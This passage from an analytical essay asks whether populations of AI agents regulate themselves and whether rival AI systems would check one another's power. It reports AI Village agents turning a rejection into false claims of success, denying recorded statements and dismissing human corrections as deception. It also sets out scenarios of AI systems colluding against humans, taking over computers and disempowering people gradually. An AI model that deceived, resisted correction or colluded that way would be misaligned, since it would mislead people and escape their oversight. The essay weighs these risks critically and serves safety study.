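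Like Manik and Wang's study of corrective replies, this work has no control. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a controlled test on a human news site by giving randomly chosen comments one false vote each. A false upvote raised the final score by about 25% on average, while later readers largely corrected a false downvote, so the crowd regulated itself in only one direction. The same experiment on Moltbook would be cheap and would separate correction from imitation much better than observing the site would.

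It is also unclear how much of the behaviour originates with the agents. People set them up and can instruct them, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report by the company Wiz on an exposed database with millions of access keys. The report's title describes Moltbook as a network that "Any Human Can Control". Anyone with an agent's key could have posted in its name. A post that looks like spontaneous enforcement of a norm may therefore come from an agent's training, its owner's instructions or a person pretending to be an agent.

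### The AI Village

People intervene more openly in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies pursue shared goals using their own computers and a group chat. It started with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 running eight hours a day. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and wrote about it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. She describes cases rather than measurements, and stresses that the Village isn't a controlled experiment.

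Several of the cases concern the accuracy of members' beliefs, which any working group needs to regulate. In one, the agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this reply as approval, repeated the claim in later messages, and eventually told people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. They treated each repetition as evidence for the next, and no agent doubted the claim strongly enough to stop it from spreading.

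On another occasion, an agent playing a game accidentally admitted in the chat that it was the saboteur, then confidently denied having said so. Although a second agent produced the timestamped record, the denial led some of the others to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

Outside correction did not always work either. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined, and when people told them it didn't exist, they treated this as an attempt to deceive them. Simpler interventions were more effective. When some agents stopped work early, others tended to follow, and the organisers eventually restored activity by designing a rule that automatically reminded idle agents to work.

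Kozobarich chose these cases because they reveal problems. She reports that the agents usually accept human corrections without trouble, and that within a session they often check their logs and catch mismatches between what they remember and what they did. One would need to know how many errors the group corrected for each one it amplified, but nobody has counted them.

### Missing controls and missing successes

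None of the live systems has a comparison run with the feedback cut. The nearest substitute is the petrol stations without competitors. Another is the period after the Flash Crash, when shares with and without the new trading pauses could be compared, because the pauses covered the S&P 500 from June 2010 and a wider group only from September. But that comparison tests a designed rule, so it doesn't show whether traders can manage without one.

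Human intervention also affects more than the recovery. Trading firms told US regulators that uncertainty about which trades the exchanges would cancel could make them less willing to trade. The prospect of cancellations may therefore have reduced the number of buyers, so the interacting programs may not have caused the failure on their own.

Selective reporting distorts the evidence further. Suppose 1,000 populations of interacting programs run for a year and 10 of them fail. If researchers describe every failure but only 1% of the other populations, the published record will contain ten failures and about ten successes, making it look as though half of all such populations fail. The bias also hides harmful stability, because programs that keep a price too high cause no crash for anyone to investigate.

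The record does sometimes include ordinary trading days. On the three days before the Flash Crash, about 200 intermediary accounts handled about 45% of E-mini trading, and the market absorbed their trades without a comparable fall. Kirilenko and colleagues analysed those days only to compare them with the day of the crash.

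## The argument that rival AI systems will keep one another in check

Some writers expect future AI systems, each far more capable than any person, to restrain one another much as rival politicians, companies and courts do now. The regulated variable would be each system's power, and people would be safer because no system could gain too much.

### Who expects balance and who would build it

The fullest version of this argument is Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*. It describes civilisation as a framework in which people and organisations cooperate voluntarily, and proposes letting AI systems join it. Each system would be a small player among many, held in check by the joint activity of the others, and would have a reason to uphold the rules that let it trade with them. The chapter argues that in such a world "we need not worry about their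 goal structure", because a system could get more resources only by offering something in return.

The argument is modeled on the US Constitution, which sets institutions with conflicting aims against one another rather than relying on officials to be virtuous. The chapter also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thought a great many AIs stopping the occasional bad actor was far more likely than one AI being a billion times more powerful than everything else.

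The science-fiction writer David Brin has made a similar case for years. A passage in IEET's *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights* imagines ordinary people looking up at a great variety of powerful minds that compete under civil rules and hold one another to account. It compares these people to citizens who can't follow arguments about science or finance but are reassured when experts check each other's work. In *The future is not determined by AI’s capabilities*, Brin (2026) calls such competition the only method that ever tamed human predators.

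But Brin doesn't expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check unaided. Brin (2024), in *Contemplating life*, warns that in the emerging world of AI "all of the attractor states currently draw towards predation". Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, asks for incentives that make the top AI systems distinct individuals, rewards for exposing a rival's faults, and a rule allowing systems that grow and behave well to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones.

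In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write that "power must check power", and they too mean checks that people would build, such as a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring software. They also state that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself.

The engineer Eric Drexler also bases his argument on how AI is structured. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that perform limited tasks, rather than a few agents with goals of their own. His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that AI will create pressures towards cooperation, "but not automatically".

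Brin, Drexler, and Evans and colleagues could all be right even if unplanned balance never occurs. The Foresight Institute's position is in between, since people would supply property rights, contracts and secure computers, but nobody would steer the system towards balance. Altman's remark mentions no institutions at all. The claim tested here is that rivalry by itself is enough, and it needs five premises:

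1. There will be many AI systems of comparable power.
2. Their interests will differ.
3. Each will gain by resisting another's excess.
4. That resistance will be fast and strong enough.
5. The resulting balance will protect people.

The argument needs all five. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold would be about 33%. (If one fails, people aren't necessarily doomed, but they need some other protection.)

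### Comparable power

Small differences in growth can destroy a balance. Suppose ten AI systems start out equal, nine grow by 5% a month and one grows by 10%. The leader overtakes the other nine combined once

$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.05}\right)^n > 9,$$

which takes just under four years. Until then, an alliance of all nine could still outmatch it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think one system might win through a breakthrough and an early lead. But they describe this as a hard call in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

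The leader's advantage might not last, because rivals can copy its methods and specialists can beat it at particular tasks. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) links the disagreement to different views of human intelligence. If human reasoning has many flaws that are easy to leave out of a machine, the first developer to leave them out gets a huge lead, but if it is already close to ideal, a modest alliance could probably defeat any one AI. The essay finds neither extreme very plausible. Cost also matters, and *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* points out that Drexler says little about the trend towards very large models that only a few developers can afford.

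Resisting a leader can itself be dangerous. The Foresight Institute worries that if one country seems close to an AI that could take over the world, its rivals will have a reason to attack first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to turn this threat into a stable deterrent, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. That might preserve the balance, but the attacks could harm people who live near the targets.

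### Different interests

AI systems can be numerous without being rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies working towards the same end as parts of one AI. Copies of one model could still have different interests if their owners gave them competing tasks, but they would share whatever flaws and preferences their training had left in them. Brin concedes the point in his first condition, since he thinks rivalry is impossible among systems that one corporation or government controls.

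Differences between AI systems might help even if none had quite the right values. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* considers a huge number of AIs, each with roughly human values plus random mistakes. If the mistakes were independent and the AIs had equal bargaining power, the mistakes would cancel out and the AIs would agree on what people want. The essay calls the assumption of independent mistakes wildly optimistic, and the measurements of shared errors in language models support that judgment.

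Drexler's services avoid the problem differently, because they need no interests of their own. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that evolution made survival a precondition for every animal, whereas developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks. This difference is a good reason to doubt that AI systems must seek power, but it also removes the motive for rivalry, so one service checks another only if somebody gave it that job.

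### Whether resistance pays

Rivals may share the proceeds of each other's excesses instead of opposing them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs agreeing on which property belongs to which of them, with no reason to include people in the agreement. An AI could rob people without losing its reputation with other AIs, just as a person can take eggs from a hen without being seen as a thief by the people he trades with.

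*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion from history. Colonial powers that hated each other still divided up other people's land. The essay attributes this to how often each side talked to the others. Suppose a tribe offers to help one colonial power against another. The two powers meet far more often with each other than with the tribe, so they have many chances to discover the offer, use it as a bargaining chip and agree on something better for both, even if they don't trust or like each other.

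A rough calculation shows when a conspirator would do better to betray the plot. Suppose $n$ AI systems could take property worth $V$ from people and divide it equally. The plot succeeds with probability $q$, and each conspirator loses $L$ if it fails. Exposing the plot pays if people offer a reward $r$ greater than

$$\frac{qV}{n} - (1-q)L.$$

With $V = 100$, $L = 10$ and an even chance of success, two conspirators would each need a reward of more than 20. Twenty conspirators would need no reward, because each would lose 2.5 on average by joining the plot. Large numbers therefore help, as the Foresight Institute expects.

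When $q$ approaches 1, each of the twenty would need a reward of only 5, but people might no longer be able to provide it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* with the example of a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children. The children can reward informers from a treasure chest until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

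A reader of *A Common-Sense Case* replied that AI systems with partly human-friendly aims would naturally unite around human welfare. The reader compared them to the Allies in the Second World War, who had democracy in common, while their enemies had little to hold them together. This could work if enough AI systems have such aims to begin with. But part of the protection would then come from aims that developers gave the systems, rather than from rivalry alone.

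Law might give AI systems another reason to resist. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete, which would give them a stake in keeping those institutions working. But the University of Oxford's lecture announcement *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) suggests that people value law partly because they forget things, have biases and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations would have less reason to value it. The Foresight Institute itself warns that AIs able to read one another's code might make binding commitments that people can't match.

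Drexler considers collusion fragile because a single honest critic can expose it. That is plausible when people set up the critics and keep the systems apart. The pricing programs described earlier had no such arrangements, and they learned to collude at buyers' expense.

### Speed, strength and what competition rewards

Even rivals willing to intervene may respond too late or too weakly. The Foresight Institute quotes a scenario by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI takes over most of the world's computers and runs millions or billions of cooperating copies of itself. The other systems would have to notice and respond before the copies outnumbered them. Drexler thinks advanced AI could make defence so strong that attack becomes pointless, but somebody would have to deploy those defences before an attack.

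Rivalry between AI systems may not prevent harm that builds slowly. A system has a reason to resist a rival that threatens its computers, but not necessarily one that sells people something addictive. It may have to sell the same thing to compete.

Dan Hendrycks, one of the three writers on deterrence, developed this concern in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, developers base new ones on existing ones, and the more successful ones spread, so they meet the conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that take over human jobs, deceive others and gain power. A company that refused to use such systems would lose ground to one that did, so rivalry would spread the bad behaviour it was supposed to restrain.

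AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives examples of how AI could make competition more harmful. Shoppers don't compare every price, so a company can treat its workers somewhat better than it has to. If AI tools found the cheapest offer every time, companies would lose that leeway. Competition might also push companies to use AI to find pesticides whose harm is hard to trace back to them.

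The page also gives counterarguments. It reports no known case in which this sort of competition threatened human survival, and it suggests that AI could make competition less destructive. For instance, better information about who is ahead in an arms race could persuade the losing side to stop.

Selection doesn't have to favour harmful systems either. If buyers reward honesty and can recognise it, honest systems should spread, as accurate agents did in the arithmetic market that fined wrong answers. Hendrycks's argument is most convincing where buyers can't observe the harm or someone else suffers it.

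None of this shows that a single dominant AI would be safer. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the risks of one, including values that nobody can later change, a ruthless contest for control of the system, and a single point of failure. Someone could reject the claim that rivalry produces a safe balance and still prefer many AI systems to one.

### Whose needs fix the set point

Even if the first four premises are true and AI systems hold one another in a lasting balance, whether people benefit depends on which conditions that balance maintains. Daisyworld's temperature suits daisies because their growth controls it. Rabbits there would have no such influence, so if they needed a different temperature, they would die and the daisies would keep regulating it as before.

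People can influence an AI population only if harming people also harms the AI systems, or if someone with enough power acts on people's behalf. At present, harming people usually does harm the systems, at least indirectly, because people build the computers, pay for the services and can switch the systems off.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this dependence could end in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In one of his stories, companies adopt software that automates management, and the most automated ones outcompete the rest because they make decisions and close deals faster. They increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, energy and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, the web is too well defended and too closely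 tied to their basic needs to shut down. It slowly uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

No AI in this story has to attack anyone. If one company slows down to protect people, another takes over its business. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process because it leads to much the same result whichever agents carry it out. The web could be very stable and contain plenty of rivals.

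Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this concern to politics and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. Losses of human influence in one area can also speed up losses in another. For example, automated companies could spend profits lobbying for laws that favour further automation.

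People could lose their influence abruptly even if their share of the economy shrinks gradually. Imagine a change to an AI service that cuts people's spending on it by 20% and raises automated companies' spending by 2%. If people provide a share $h$ of the revenue, total revenue changes by

$$0.02\,(1-h) - 0.20\,h.$$

When people provide half the revenue, the change loses the seller 9%, so it has a good reason not to make it. When they provide 5%, the change gains it 0.9%. The switch comes at one eleventh, or about 9%. Above that level the market protects people from this change, and below it the market rewards sellers for harming them. (These numbers are invented, and the threshold would differ for every decision.)

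#### Trade and ownership

The Foresight Institute replies that AI systems could still benefit from trading with people because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising and trading. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. If an AI system can do a person's daily work for $5, nobody has much reason to pay the person more than $5. Both sides may gain from the trade, but the person will still go hungry if a day's food costs $10.

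Scarce computing would let workers charge more. In a newsletter, Clark summarises a forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. The person in the example could then charge up to about $50. But Patel expects the shortage to end once robots make most of the equipment. While it lasted, AI companies could also outbid people who wanted to use computing themselves.

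People might not need wages if they owned the automated companies. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that ownership would last, and compare it to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the power to make every important decision. They predict that the humans in that city would eventually take control, though they can't say when.

The comparison assumes an enormous gap in ability, and human societies offer a more hopeful example. Retired people own a great deal that younger people could take by force, and mostly they keep it. But younger people love some of the old and expect to be old themselves. An AI system doesn't expect to become an old person, so it would need some other reason to leave people's property alone.

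#### Lovelock's cool Earth

Lovelock, who invented Daisyworld, was more optimistic. In *Novacene* (2019), written with Bryan Appleyard, he predicted that electronic beings thousands of times quicker than people would design and build their own successors. He expected them to live peacefully with the rest of life because both need a cool planet. Electronic beings might tolerate more heat than people can, but he thought an Earth much hotter than about 50°C would become too destructive for them as well, so they would want to keep the living things that help cool it.

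Regulation in Daisyworld depends on this kind of link, and it would be reassuring if the link held. One weakness is that AI systems can adapt. The evolving daisies stopped regulating the temperature when they could get used to it, and a machine's designers could give it better cooling or move it somewhere colder. Machines might also cool the planet with mirrors instead of forests. Even if they did need living things, plants and microbes do the most to cool the Earth, not people.

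A shared need for coolness also wouldn't stop each system from heating the planet a little. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* asks whether AIs would care if their waste heat made life difficult for people. It is a small issue today. Worldwide energy use is roughly 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. At the commonly assumed sensitivity of about 0.8°C per watt per square metre, one degree of eventual warming from waste heat would take some 30 times as much energy. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would reach that level in about 115 years, and at 30% a year in about 13. (Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.)

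As with the shared lake, each operator would get the full benefit of running more machines but share the extra heat with everyone, so wanting a cool planet wouldn't be enough to keep it cool.

Temperature is also the condition on which people and machines are most likely to agree. Their needs differ more on others:

| Shared condition | What people need | What AI systems need |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Warm enough for crops, cool enough for the body | Cool enough to get rid of waste heat |
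| Oxygen | About a fifth of the air | None, and it corrodes metal |
| Land | Farms and homes | Sites for power plants, factories and data centres |
| People's income | Enough to live on | Enough to pay for AI services, while people are still important customers |

The connection in the last row keeps the two groups' interests together for now. It is strong as long as AI companies earn most of their money, directly or indirectly, from people. Even today it doesn't cover every AI system, since agents that run on stolen computers, like those in Crawley and Tanaka's model, don't need customers.

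#### Living alongside a stronger group

People might also be safe if AI systems had no use for what people own. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib describes a simple peaceful outcome, "ignoring each other", in which AIs with different aims go off to collect resources elsewhere, perhaps on Jupiter. But the first AI systems will be on Earth, where the power stations and factories are, and they would have to forgo the most convenient resources for long enough to leave.

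Unequal groups can have friendly relations even when the weaker one decides little. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* gives the example of cats, which have been very successful at getting people to feed them, stroke them and take them to the vet. People also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats have no say in that decision. As a result, the number of cats may stay fairly steady at a level that suits people.
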